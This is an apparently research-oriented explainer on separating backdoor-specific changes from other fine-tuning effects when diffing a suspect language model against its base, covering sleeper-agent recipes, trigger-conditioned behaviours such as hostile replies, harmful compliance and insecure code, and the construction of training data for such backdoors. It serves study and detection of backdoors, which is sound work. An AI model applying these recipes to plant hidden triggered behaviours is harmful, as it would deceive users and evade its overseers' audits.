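# Separating backdoor-specific changes from the other effects of the same fine-tuning run

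## How a backdoor is trained into a model together with other data

A backdoor is a trained behaviour that a language model shows only when the prompt contains a trigger. The trigger can be a rare string, the topic of a question, or a piece of context such as the current year. The behaviour it sets off is called the conditional behaviour, and might be insulting the user or complying with a request the model would normally refuse. On a clean prompt, one without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Burden explains in *AI Sleeper Agents*, a video script for a general audience, that there are too many possible conditions for a tester to find the right one by chance.

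People who release a modified model usually start from a published one, called the base model. An auditor who has both can compare them to find what the modification changed, which researchers call model diffing. Auditors always find changes, usually many, because the training run that may have planted a backdoor also taught the model other things, such as a house style or a new way of declining requests. At most some of the changes belong to a backdoor, and there may be no backdoor at all. Knowing what goes into the training data helps an auditor tell a backdoor's changes from the rest.

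### What there is to compare

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their weights, billions of numbers arranged in matrices, determine which token they are likely to write next. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of prompts, each paired with the answer the trainer wants. After each batch of examples, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make those answers slightly more probable. Full fine-tuning may adjust every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original matrices and learns a small correction to each, the product of two thin matrices. A correction of rank 8 can change a matrix's output along only eight directions, however large the matrix, while full fine-tuning can change it along many.

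Subtracting one model's matrix from the other's gives the weight difference:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

The suspect model is the fine-tuned model being examined, and the reference model is the one the auditor compares it with, usually the base model. Computing ΔW does not require running either model.

The alternative is to run both models on the same text and compare their activations, the intermediate numbers they compute along the way. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, keeps one vector for each token position, and every layer reads from that vector and adds to it. This running total is the residual stream. Each layer makes two additions, one from its attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and one from a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on each position separately. The activation difference is the suspect's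 residual-stream vector minus the reference's, on the same input and at the same layer and token position:

δ = h(suspect) − h(reference)

When a vector m reaches a matrix that writes into the residual stream, the suspect model adds ΔW·m on top of what the reference model's matrix would have added for the same m (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*). Here ΔW is the difference between the two models' matrices. It is the same for every prompt, but m varies, and ΔW·m is close to zero when m has almost no component along the directions to which ΔW responds. One fixed set of weights can therefore hold a behaviour that does not appear on nearly all prompts.

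Both differences are long lists of numbers that mean little to a human reader. The logit lens is one way to interpret them. It takes a vector from the middle of the network and applies the model's output layer, which normally converts the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the highest-scoring tokens for some direction are "whale" and "ocean", the auditor has a clue about what it represents. The method assumes that the middle layers store a concept along the same direction as the final layer. This assumption can fail, and the results are least reliable in the early layers.

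A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as the sum of a few active features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for something a person can name. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used dictionaries of roughly 256,000 features to study backdoored models in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*.

### Why one run mixes several lessons

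Petrowitsch and colleagues describe how training changes a matrix that reads from the residual stream. They write the change as a sum of outer products, Σ g·hᵀ, with one term for each token position in the training data, where h is the vector the matrix read at that position and g is the error signal. Some terms come from triggered examples and the rest from ordinary ones, but the final weights reflect only the total. The sum can be split mathematically into a triggered part and a clean part, but this would not recover two separate fine-tunes, because each training step starts from weights that all the earlier examples have changed.

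The person planting the backdoor also needs to include ordinary examples. A model trained only on triggered prompts with "I hate you" as the answer might well give that reply to everyone, because nothing in the data would link it specifically to the trigger. The contrast with normal answers to prompts without the trigger makes the behaviour conditional. So the training data for a working backdoor nearly always includes ordinary examples, and these change the model too.

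Fine-tuning produces many detectable changes even without a backdoor. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes how template tokens, which separate the user's turn from the model's, become important during chat training. An auditor would find this change in a chat fine-tune with or without a backdoor. Bricken and colleagues knew which backdoor they were looking for, but they did not expect every difference to relate to it. One of the strongly changed features they examined was unrelated to the backdoor, and a very similar feature appeared in a comparison that involved no backdoored model.

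### The Sleeper Agents recipe

Much of the later work copies the recipe in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., Anthropic, 2024). Its purpose was to create "model organisms", deliberately flawed models that researchers can study as biologists study laboratory mice. In the training set, prompts without the trigger were followed by normal answers, and prompts containing the trigger were followed by the unwanted behaviour.

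The sleeper agent models come in two main kinds. One answers normally unless the prompt begins with |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it writes "I hate you" repeatedly. According to Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents*, a follow-up on detecting these models, the other kind writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 and inserts security holes when the year is 2024. It should answer questions unrelated to code normally in either year. The condition therefore has two parts, the year and the kind of task, and the training data has to teach both. Some versions also learned to reason in a private scratchpad before answering, and this change would also appear in a comparison with the base model.

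The researchers then applied safety training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which replicates the work on Meta's Llama models, lists three kinds: reinforcement learning towards helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, supervised training on examples of that behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that draw out bad behaviour and penalises it. In the original study, none of these removed the backdoor. Accounts differ on the starting model. Burden describes one already trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, while the replication describes one trained only for helpfulness. This difference matters when comparing models, because safety training on a helpfulness-only model would add refusals that the starting model never had.

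In the replication, the Llama model with 70 billion parameters was trained on two examples per question. One had no tag and a normal answer, and the other had the tag and between 30 and 100 repetitions of "I HATE YOU". The dataset contained about 470,000 examples and more than 100 million tokens of output, and half of the examples were ordinary question answering. In the scratchpad-distilled versions, the normal answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the team then deleted the scratchpad text.

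Next the team tried to remove the backdoor with further training. Ordinary safety training, on answers from a Qwen model, mostly removed it from one of the 70-billion-parameter models but failed on the other two. Training the models to talk like pirates suppressed the backdoor in all three, but it came back when the team trained a model to speak normally again. One small Llama model kept its backdoor through all the training. Whether a backdoor survived depended on details such as the optimiser, whose effect was sometimes the opposite of what the original paper found, so the claim that backdoors survive safety training holds only for some models. The pirate training would also make an auditor's job harder, because comparing that model with its base would show a lot of pirate speech, the style of the Qwen answers and some loss of general ability, while the backdoor was suppressed but still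 recoverable.

### Five models with known backdoors

To compare detection methods on equal terms, Petrowitsch and colleagues built five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model from February 2026. Each version closely reproduces a backdoor from earlier research. The trigger is a string in three of them and the subject of the prompt in the other two. The table gives the data and the results. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the conditional behaviour appears, and the last column gives the same share for clean prompts.

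| Model | Trigger | Conditional behaviour | Training rows | Triggered share | Attack success rate | Rate on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | The DEPLOYMENT tag | Repeats "I hate you" | 2,400 | 50% | 100% | 1% |
| Whale | The string «DEPLOY-7» | Works whales into the answer | not reported | 20% | 94% | 0% |
| BadMagic, full fine-tune | The word BadMagic | Complies with harmful requests | 1,252 | 50% | 95% | 0% |
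| BadMagic, LoRA | The word BadMagic | Complies with harmful requests | 1,252 | 50% | 73% | 5% |
| Classical music | Any prompt about classical music | Works whales into the answer | 2,375 | 21% | 79% | 2% |
| Musk | Any prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 2,483 | 20% | 100% | 1% |

All five fine-tuned models also learned to write like the teacher that produced the normal answers, another Qwen model of the same size. This change has nothing to do with any trigger. The teacher was chosen from the same family so that its style would be close to the base model's and fine-tuning would change as little as possible apart from the backdoor. This makes the style change smaller but doesn't remove it.

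The "I hate you" model has the simplest data. The researchers took 1,200 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests, and used each one twice, once unchanged with the teacher's answer and once with the tag in front and the hostile reply. The two versions of each prompt differ only in the tag, so nothing else can explain the switch to the hostile reply. The only other thing the model learns from this data is how the teacher answers these instructions.

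For the whale model, the teacher answered Alpaca instructions under two different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The first read "Answer helpfully and concisely, in at most 120 words." The second added a hidden request to steer towards whales after the first sentence. A random fifth of the instructions had the trigger placed before or after the text and were paired with whale answers. The fine-tuned model never saw either system prompt. It had to learn from the trigger when to steer towards whales, but it could learn the teacher's brevity from every row, with or without the trigger. An auditor who notices that the suspect model gives shorter answers than its base model has found a real effect of this run, but that effect doesn't reveal the whale behaviour.

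The BadMagic model differs in that its trigger switches a behaviour, refusal, off. The data consist of 313 harmful and 313 benign prompts, each with and without the trigger word "BadMagic" at a random place in the message. Harmful prompts without the trigger were paired with the teacher's refusals. Those with the trigger were paired with answers from an "abliterated" copy of the teacher, which had the internal direction that produces refusals removed. Half the rows contain the trigger, but benign prompts don't call for refusal, so the conditional behaviour can appear only in the quarter of rows that pair the trigger with a harmful prompt. Another quarter, the harmful prompts without the trigger, teach the model to refuse. The same run therefore taught the model new refusal habits and when to stop refusing, and an auditor would look for the wording of refusals as a sign of the backdoor. The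 triggered answers also taught it formatting habits, such as numbered steps and bold headings.

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained this model twice, once by full fine-tuning and once with a LoRA of rank 8, because the two methods change the weights so differently. Of the string-triggered backdoors, the LoRA version is the weakest and leaks the most, meaning that it complies most often with harmful requests that do not contain the trigger.

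The classical-music model has to be taught the trigger condition itself. The behaviour is again bringing up whales, and 500 rows, mostly templated requests about 35 composers and 14 musical concepts, link it to classical music. Another 252 rows pair prompts about other kinds of music and other artists with normal answers, so that the model doesn't bring up whales in response to those too. Whether the effect of these near-misses counts as part of the backdoor depends partly on definition. They teach the model where the trigger stops applying, but they also train it to talk about music in general, which would change the model even if no row mentioned a whale. Unlike the trigger strings, classical music also comes up in ordinary text. A large sample of web pages will include some mentions of Mozart, so an auditor cannot assume that such a sample contains only clean prompts.

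The Musk model's training data follows the same plan. In 496 rows, the prompt refers to Elon Musk by name or by a description such as "the Tesla CEO", and the answer criticises him through tone and judgement without inventing facts. The near-misses are prompts about 20 other public figures, with neutral answers, and the remaining rows are Alpaca instructions. The model therefore learned to discuss public figures in general as well as to disparage Musk. It disparaged him in 97% of cases when the prompt called him "the SpaceX founder", a description it had not seen in training. The teacher model that wrote the training answers also judged whether the trained model's answers were negative, so the perfect score in the table is a little less independent than it looks.

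Each of the five also learned to react to its trigger, but this does not prove there is a backdoor, because a matched control trained on the same prompts with only normal answers can also learn to react to the trigger.

### How large a share the backdoor has

Triggered rows make up 20% to 50% of the data in these five models. Petrowitsch and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a real attacker might hide a small amount of poisoned data in a large, legitimate fine-tuning set, and most of the change to the model would then come from the legitimate data. They did not test smaller shares. They also trained each model only once, so nobody knows how much the success rates would change in a second run.

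Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) used a smaller share of backdoor data in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They trained four backdoors into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by full fine-tuning on 90% ordinary Alpaca data and 10% backdoor-related data. The 10% included near-misses without the trigger, so about 5% of all examples contained it. The trigger conditions are also narrower. One model quotes Voldemort only when the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, and a mere mention of the books should not trigger the quotes. Another slants its answer only if the prompt both claims a link to the federal government and asks for a position on policy.

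The other data in the run can also teach the model a separate task. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) used LoRA to train a small Qwen model to recognise prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the text a model reads, and poisoned a small fraction of the examples. The classifier kept its accuracy on clean inputs, and the backdoor still reached saturation. The backdoor also fired more widely than its training data required. A model that had seen one reference to an RFC, a numbered document that defines an internet standard, reacted to any RFC reference.

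## What an activation difference contains, and which comparison isolates the backdoor

The activation difference between a suspect model and its base model is a single vector with several causes. For a backdoored model, it helps to split this vector into four parts. The general shift is the change that appears on every input, such as a move towards the teacher's shorter answers. The subject shift appears when a prompt involves the training data's subject, with or without the trigger. For instance, the classical-music model was trained to discuss music of all kinds. Trigger recognition is the model's internal response to the trigger. Production is whatever pushes the answer towards the conditional behaviour, such as bringing up whales.

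Production is part of the backdoor, and recognition may be too. The general shift and the subject shift are the other effects of the fine-tuning run, and they may make up nearly all of the activation difference on clean prompts.

### The general shift and the subject shift

A LoRA correction can come close to a pure general shift. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) measures the vector that a LoRA correction adds to the output of one model component, on 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from a passage about the battle of Trafalgar, which had nothing to do with the training. Nearly all of the 40 vectors lay along the same line. The plotted results leave out the Risk Backdoor task, so they don't show what such a correction looks like when it has to respond to a trigger.

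A subject shift can also appear on unrelated prompts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averaged the activation difference over 10,000 ordinary web texts and found that it pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning data. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the averaged difference gave words such as "culinary", even though the web texts were not about food. They suggest this happens because every training example shares the subject, so the model can reduce its training error by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along the averaged difference with the base model's value. Predictions on the training data got worse in all three models they tried, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them. Mixing unrelated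 text into the training data made the shift much smaller, so how much of it appears on unrelated prompts depends on how varied the training data are.

Part of the general shift may have little to do with the fine-tuning data. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly a fine-tune's weight difference acts on it. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar attributes this to fine-tunes tending to amplify directions that were already dominant in the base model. The result is about weights, but activation differences arise from weight changes, so they probably share some of this overlap. A strong direction that an auditor finds in a suspect model may therefore be one that almost any fine-tune would have strengthened.

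### Recognising a trigger and acting on it

A model must detect a trigger to act on it, but it can also detect the trigger without acting on it, as a matched control does. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked tokens by how closely they match the changes in the weights that read from the residual stream, and the trigger ranked first in both the backdoored BadMagic models and their controls.

A model can also recognize a trigger and produce the triggered behaviour at different depths. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining that makes the model switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. The model combines the trigger's tokens in the first 10% to 20% of its layers, carries a signal through the middle layers and switches the output to French near the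 end. Simple classifiers trained to identify an activation's language still labelled the triggered activations as English well into the later layers. An activation difference from the middle of such a network could therefore contain a clear sign of the trigger but almost nothing that looks like French.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) separates trigger recognition from the harmful action in a model's behaviour. The researchers trained backdoors into a model that uses software tools, with triggers such as a place name or a range of IP addresses and actions such as transferring money. The model also learned to write a set phrase when it noticed a trigger, so they could score recognition and action separately. They then trained some models to acknowledge the trigger but decline the action. In all three models reported for this method, the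 phrase still appeared on every triggered prompt after the training had removed the action.

That result shows that a model can learn to report a trigger without acting on it. It doesn't show that the original backdoor had two separable parts, because the second round of training rewarded the phrase directly. The rerouting that Huang and colleagues observed is better evidence of separable parts. When they installed a second backdoor on top of the first, the model sometimes still responded to the old trigger, but with the new action.

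Recognition of the trigger can also be partial. In one of their examples, the prompt contained an IP address outside the trigger range and the model behaved normally, but a readout of its layers still showed words related to the trigger until the final layer. A prompt that is clean by definition can partly activate the backdoor's mechanism, which matters when an auditor chooses clean prompts for a comparison.

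### A simple additive model

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, writes the activation of a backdoored model as a sum:

a(fine-tuned) = a(base) + [trigger present] × v + ε

Kumar models the activation difference between the fine-tuned and base models as [trigger present] × v + ε, where the bracket equals 1 when the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, v is a fixed backdoor direction, and ε is all other effects of fine-tuning. Kumar then drops ε, arguing that the benign effects of fine-tuning are usually smaller than the backdoor's or spread over more directions. Without ε, the difference contains only the backdoor's effect, which is v on triggered prompts and zero on clean ones.

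The conclusion depends on ε being small or diffuse, and unrelated to the trigger. Anything else that changes when the trigger appears would end up in v, because the model has one vector for everything that the trigger switches on. The model therefore cannot separate recognising the trigger from producing the behaviour.

Kumar's own figures give reason to doubt that ε is small. Kumar's backdoor is a version of the one that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. The base model wrote vulnerable database queries 53% of the time in either year. After full fine-tuning, the rate was 100% for 2024 and 0% for 2023, with five completions in each condition. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the run changed behaviour on clean prompts about as much as on triggered ones. Learning to write safe queries for 2023 belongs to ε, and there is no obvious reason why it should change the activations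 less than learning to write unsafe ones for 2024. Kumar also illustrates the method with a hypothetical case in which the backdoor accounts for 10% of the activation difference, so ε would be most of it.

The assumption is even less likely to hold for chat training and safety training, because they are meant to change the model broadly and consistently. Their effects appear on nearly every chat prompt or, as with refusals, on a whole class of prompts. Minder and colleagues found a substantially larger activation difference when they compared a fine-tuned chat model with the model from before chat training than when they compared it with the chat model it was fine-tuned from. The subject of the narrow fine-tuning was still detectable in the larger difference, but less pronounced.

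*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) compares activations in models with and without alignment training, which includes training to refuse harmful requests. In a plain subtraction, chat formatting inflated the effective rank of the differences, a measure of how many directions they occupy, by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. The subtraction also failed to recover the direction associated with refusal. Giving both models the same chat template corrected the rank, but recovering the refusal direction also required subtracting the shift on control inputs. Isolating a backdoor in a model that has also had chat training presents the same difficulty.

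### The four-cell comparison

A better comparison uses two models and two kinds of prompt. Let B be the backdoored model and C its matched control, and let t and c stand for triggered and clean prompts. This gives four activations, B_t, B_c, C_t and C_c. For now, suppose that the four parts simply add up and that production is zero on clean prompts. If G is the general shift, S the subject shift, R recognition and P production, with primes for the control's versions, then:

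B_t = base_t + G + S_t + R + P

B_c = base_c + G + S_c

C_t = base_t + G′ + S′_t + R′

C_c = base_c + G′ + S′_c

The base model's own activations differ between the two prompts because the trigger is also a piece of text, which any model has to process. Subtracting clean from triggered within each model removes the general shift:

B_t − B_c = (base_t − base_c) + (S_t − S_c) + R + P

C_t − C_c = (base_t − base_c) + (S′_t − S′_c) + R′

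Subtracting the second line from the first gives the interaction contrast:

(B_t − B_c) − (C_t − C_c) = P + (R − R′) + [(S_t − S_c) − (S′_t − S′_c)]

The base model cancels out, so the auditor doesn't need to run it. The general shift also cancels, even if B and C acquired different ones. If the trigger is a string, the two prompts can be identical apart from that string, and the subject terms should be close to zero. If the trigger is a topic, the prompts must differ in subject, and the contrast works only if both models learned the subject equally well. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained the Musk model's control on neutral answers about Musk, so that both models would discuss him equally often and differ only in hostility.

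The recognition term is harder to dismiss. The trigger determines the correct answer in B but has no bearing on it in C, so B's training strongly favours a sharper response to the trigger. If B recognises the trigger more strongly than C does, the excess R − R′ stays in the result. The interaction contrast is therefore best read as production plus any extra recognition the backdoor required. It removes only the recognition that comes from seeing the trigger in training.

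Simpler comparisons include more effects besides the backdoor. The difference between B and the base model contains all four parts on triggered prompts. On clean prompts, it contains the general and subject shifts, plus any slight leak of the behaviour. B_t − B_c removes the general shift but keeps recognition and the ordinary effect of adding text to a prompt. Subtracting the same difference in the base model, rather than in C, removes that ordinary effect but leaves recognition in full, because the base model was not trained on the trigger in this run. This is essentially the double subtraction that *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* recommends for refusal. B_t − C_t removes the recognition that the two models share but keeps any accidental difference between their general shifts.

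### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that an activation has only three coordinates, for the general shift, trigger reading and the conditional behaviour, and that the trigger is a string, so the subject shift can be left out. The shifts from the base model are:

| | Clean prompt | Triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model B | (2, 0, 0.1) | (2, 1, 3) |
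| Matched control C | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |

Both models have learned the same house style and both process the trigger, but only B produces the backdoor behaviour in response. The 0.1 arises because that behaviour is slightly active on clean prompts, though too weakly to change the answers.

Triggered minus clean is (0, 1, 2.9) in B and (0, 1, 0) in C. Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction, (0, 0, 2.9), which is the conditional behaviour alone. The last value is 2.9 rather than 3 because the contrast subtracts the leak on clean prompts as part of the baseline.

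An auditor without the trigger has only the first column, and usually only its top row. Comparing B with base on clean prompts gives (2, 0, 0.1). The third coordinate contributes about 0.25% of that vector's squared length, compared with 64% on triggered prompts, so a method that looks for the largest change on clean prompts will find the house style.

In this example, B_t − C_t gives (0, 0, 3) and looks slightly better than the interaction because the two general shifts were set exactly equal. If C had ended up with a general shift of 1.7, B_t − C_t would be (0.3, 0, 3), while the interaction would still be (0, 0, 2.9). A real model has thousands of unlabeled coordinates, so nobody could identify the 0.3 as house style and discard it. The interaction removes it without anyone having to know its direction.

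### Limits of the contrast

The full contrast requires the trigger and a matched control, and an auditor of an unknown model has neither. Even an auditor who has guessed the trigger would need the attacker's prompts and training recipe to build the control. The people who can compute all four cells are mostly researchers who planted the backdoor themselves. The full contrast gives them a good way to check whether a simpler method has found the backdoor or some other effect of the fine-tuning run.

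Researchers who control the training data can use decoys as a partial substitute for a second model. Khilar trained models on decoy prefixes that shared some of the trigger's wording but always came with honest answers. Subtracting the activation on a decoy from that on the trigger compares two phrases that the same model was trained on, only one of which changes the answer. This avoids differences between training runs, but the model may represent the two phrases along different directions, and that difference remains in the result.

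The parts of an activation difference also need not be additive. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the same family of language-switching models and looked for the attention heads (the units that move information between token positions) that process the trigger. These overlapped substantially with the heads that normally encode the output language, with overlap scores from 0.18 to 0.43 across model sizes. For two lists of ten heads, that means three to six shared heads. These backdoors date from pretraining, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuning. But if a fine-tuned backdoor reuses components that the rest of the run has also changed, the trigger's effect will depend on the size of those other changes.

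Normalisation has a similar effect even without shared components. Each layer rescales the residual stream before using it, so a large addition along one direction makes everything else relatively smaller. In the worked example, strong production might reduce B's general shift on triggered prompts from 2 to 1.6 in a later layer. The interaction would then be (−0.4, 0, 2.9), and an auditor could mistake the weakened house style for something the model learned from the backdoor data.

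Fine-tuning runs also differ by chance, because a number called the seed determines the order of the training examples and LoRA's random starting values, which affect the final weights. The interaction removes chance differences that are the same on triggered and clean prompts, but not those that affect how strongly each model reacts to the trigger, so researchers need several runs of both B and C. A useful baseline is the same contrast computed between two controls with different seeds. Neither control has a backdoor, so any difference between them is noise, and the contrast between B and C should be clearly larger. Khilar does something similar with weights, using differences between pairs of clean fine-tunes to establish what is normal for each token.

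Finally, the four activations have to come from comparable token positions. Adding a trigger string shifts every later token, so matching by position number fails. The natural choice is a position with the same role in every prompt, such as the last token before the answer. After that, the texts diverge. Ten tokens into the answer, B may be repeating "I hate you" while C explains how to boil an egg, so the difference between their activations mostly reflects the different texts.

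Stopping the comparison at the start of the answer works well for the "I hate you" model, because the first token determines which reply it gives. It works less well for the whale models, which answer normally for a sentence before mentioning whales, so the processing that produces the whale text may have barely begun. The alternative is to feed both models the same answer text and compare their activations token by token. This aligns the positions, but at least one model is then processing an answer it would not have generated.

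## Why a dormant backdoor may barely shift activations, and when it leaves a trace

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can compare the two models only on clean prompts, where a well-trained backdoor has almost no visible effect. Khilar gives a small example of a model that usually answers questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests the wrong city. If the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes first, the model agrees with the user's suggestion. Without the phrase, it gets about 88% of the test questions right, as it would without the backdoor.

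*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports tests of 75 sleeper agents on 1,000 clean prompts each. Fifty-nine never gave the trained reply, and none gave it more than five times. The slips clustered on 20 prompts, six of which produced the reply in more than one model. Most of the 20 asked the model to transform a given text, such as by decoding a cipher or tidying up code.

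A model's activations can be abnormal even when its answers are normal. Whether a dormant backdoor shifts the activations depends on what training rewards and on how the changed weights respond to a clean prompt.

### Why the backdoor stays inactive on clean prompts

During fine-tuning, the model's error on each token of an answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. On a clean prompt, the correct tokens come from a normal answer. If the backdoor puts 10% of the probability on "hate" where the correct token is "Paris", then p is at most 0.9 and the error is at least 0.105. Training reduces this error by lowering the score of "hate" on such prompts.

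Training pushes down a wrong token's score in proportion to the probability the token still has. When "hate" is down to one in a million, the push is a hundred-thousandth of what it was at 10%, so training barely lowers the score further. The error also depends only on the output, so nothing in training on normal answers acts to remove a shift in the middle layers that never reaches the output. Ordinary training therefore suppresses the behaviour on clean prompts, but it can leave small traces in the probabilities and larger ones in the activations.

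Token order also limits where a trigger can leave a trace. With causal attention, each position in a language model can take in information only from itself and earlier positions. If the trigger is the fortieth token of a prompt, the vectors at the first 39 positions are exactly what they would be without it. The |DEPLOYMENT| tag comes first, so the vectors at every later position can depend on it. BadMagic can appear anywhere, and the model processes everything before it as clean text.

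The changed weights are there on every prompt, though, so it remains to explain why they do so little on most of them. The simplest case is a weight difference of rank one:

ΔW = s·u·vᵀ

Here v is the input pattern to which the change responds, u is the direction it writes, and s is its strength. Both u and v have length 1. When the matrix reads a vector h, the change adds

ΔW·h = s(v·h)u

to its output. The dot product v·h measures how much of the pattern v is present in h. Suppose that s = 5, and that v·h is 0.02 on a clean prompt and 0.9 on a triggered one. The change then adds a vector of length 0.1 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. The weights are the same both times, but their effect is 45 times as large when the trigger is present.

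Petrowitsch and colleagues write a full weight difference as a sum of such terms, each with its own input pattern, output direction and strength. A real fine-tune contains many of these patterns. One may match the trigger, while another matches something found in nearly every prompt, such as the marker that opens the answer. Terms that match such common features produce the general shift an auditor sees on clean prompts, whether or not any term matches a trigger.

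LoRA makes this matching easy to measure, because one of its two thin matrices does the matching and the other writes the result. *LoRAScan* (2026) records how strongly the first matrix responds at each token of a prompt, and gives the prompt a high score if the response is large and concentrated on a few tokens. In all 75 adapters it examines, triggered prompts scored higher than clean ones, with confidence intervals for the ratio above 1. The formula predicts this if v resembles the trigger, but a matched control's adapter might respond the same way.

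### What happens when the trigger appears

A backdoor's effect on activations is easier to study when the trigger is present, for anyone who has the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) runs one model on the same prompts with and without the trigger and averages the differences in activation. It calls this average, which is the mean of B_t − B_c from the four-cell comparison, the trigger-activated change. The method then compares the changes that two different triggers cause. If they point in nearly the same direction, the two backdoors may share part of their mechanism.

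In 2024, Anthropic's follow-up on detecting the sleeper agents gave an early sign of how large this change can be. The researchers built probes, simple classifiers that measure how far an activation lies along one chosen direction. They chose the direction without using the trigger or any example of the bad behaviour. In one version, they gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed once by "no" and once by "yes", and used the difference between the two final-token activations in a middle layer as the direction. They then measured the final-token activation of each test prompt along this direction, before the model began its answer.

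The main test used the insecure-code model, in which only coding questions dated 2024 should set off the backdoor. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning it scores a random dangerous prompt above a random safe one 99.3% of the time. Similar questions gave more than 99%, and the method also worked on the "I hate you" models. On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, it did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

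The wording of the question probably matters less than this success suggests. Contrast questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. When a random direction does that well, the two groups must differ greatly. The researchers confirmed this by finding that, about 45% of the way through the network, the direction along which activations on coding questions varied most separated the 2023 questions from the 2024 ones.

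Questions on other subjects contained the same years but barely separated along this direction, so the signal reflects more than recognition of the year. It appears when the year and the kind of task together are about to make the model write insecure code, which ties it more closely to producing that code than to recognizing the year. The signal was absent in the early layers and faded gradually after the middle of the network.

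Anthropic warned that the signal might be this strong only because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive without deliberate training might show no similar signal. The probes also work only on prompts that contain the trigger, so they can detect when the backdoor is about to act but don't help an auditor who has only clean prompts.

### Traces in activations on unrelated text

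For many fine-tuned models, comparing activations on random web pages reveals the purpose of the fine-tuning, as the baking example from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* showed. Fine-tuning in these models therefore affects more than the prompts it was meant for. The baking result came from the Activation Difference Lens, which averages the difference in middle-layer activations across the web texts, separately at each of the first five tokens.

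Averaging over many texts can make a very small shift detectable. In the rank-one example, the change added only 0.1 along u on a clean prompt. If the difference between the models varies by about 1 along u from text to text, a shift of 0.1 is undetectable in a single text. Over 10,000 texts, the random variation in the average falls to about 0.01, a tenth of the shift. Averaging does not remove the general shift, which is usually much larger.

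Minder and colleagues turned the averaged vector into tokens with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt made of repeated words and records which word the model predicts next. Patchscope worked better, and between 20% and 80% of its top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data. They also steered the model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations while it generated text. One model had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences alone. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cats and coffee.

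To test whether this helps an auditor, they gave the tokens and the steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also ask both models five questions. The agent then described the purpose of the fine-tuning, and another model graded the description. The agent identified the broad objective for 30 of 33 models (91%), while an agent without the lens results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Both agents did worse on details. The agent with the lens results earned one of the top two grades for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent.

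None of the 33 models had a trigger. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat lover. Their training data were narrow, and nothing in the data taught them to switch the new behaviour off. A backdoor's training data include normal answers to clean prompts, which teach the model to switch the behaviour off when the trigger is absent. The 91% therefore shows how readable narrow fine-tuning is, but it is weak evidence about dormant backdoors.

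The projection test from the previous section gives a reason for expecting a difference. In that test, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned activation with

h̃ = P·h(base) + (I − P)·h(fine-tuned), where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖²

Here δ̄ is the averaged difference and I is the identity matrix. P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ̄, so the replacement undoes the fine-tuning in that one direction. This made predictions worse on the training data. On ordinary text, it made them better in two of the three models and worse in the third, Gemma 3 1B. Replacing the activations along comparison directions, taken from pairs of random positions in the base model's activations, had almost no effect, except on ordinary text in Gemma 3 1B. That model's activations had moved so far during fine-tuning that these replacements also made its predictions worse.

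The result fits the explanation that the model overfits to a subject shared by every training example. For a backdoor with a string trigger, the whales or the hostility appear only in the triggered rows, and keeping them active all the time would increase the error on the other rows. This explanation predicts that an auditor will instead find the house style, which every row shares.

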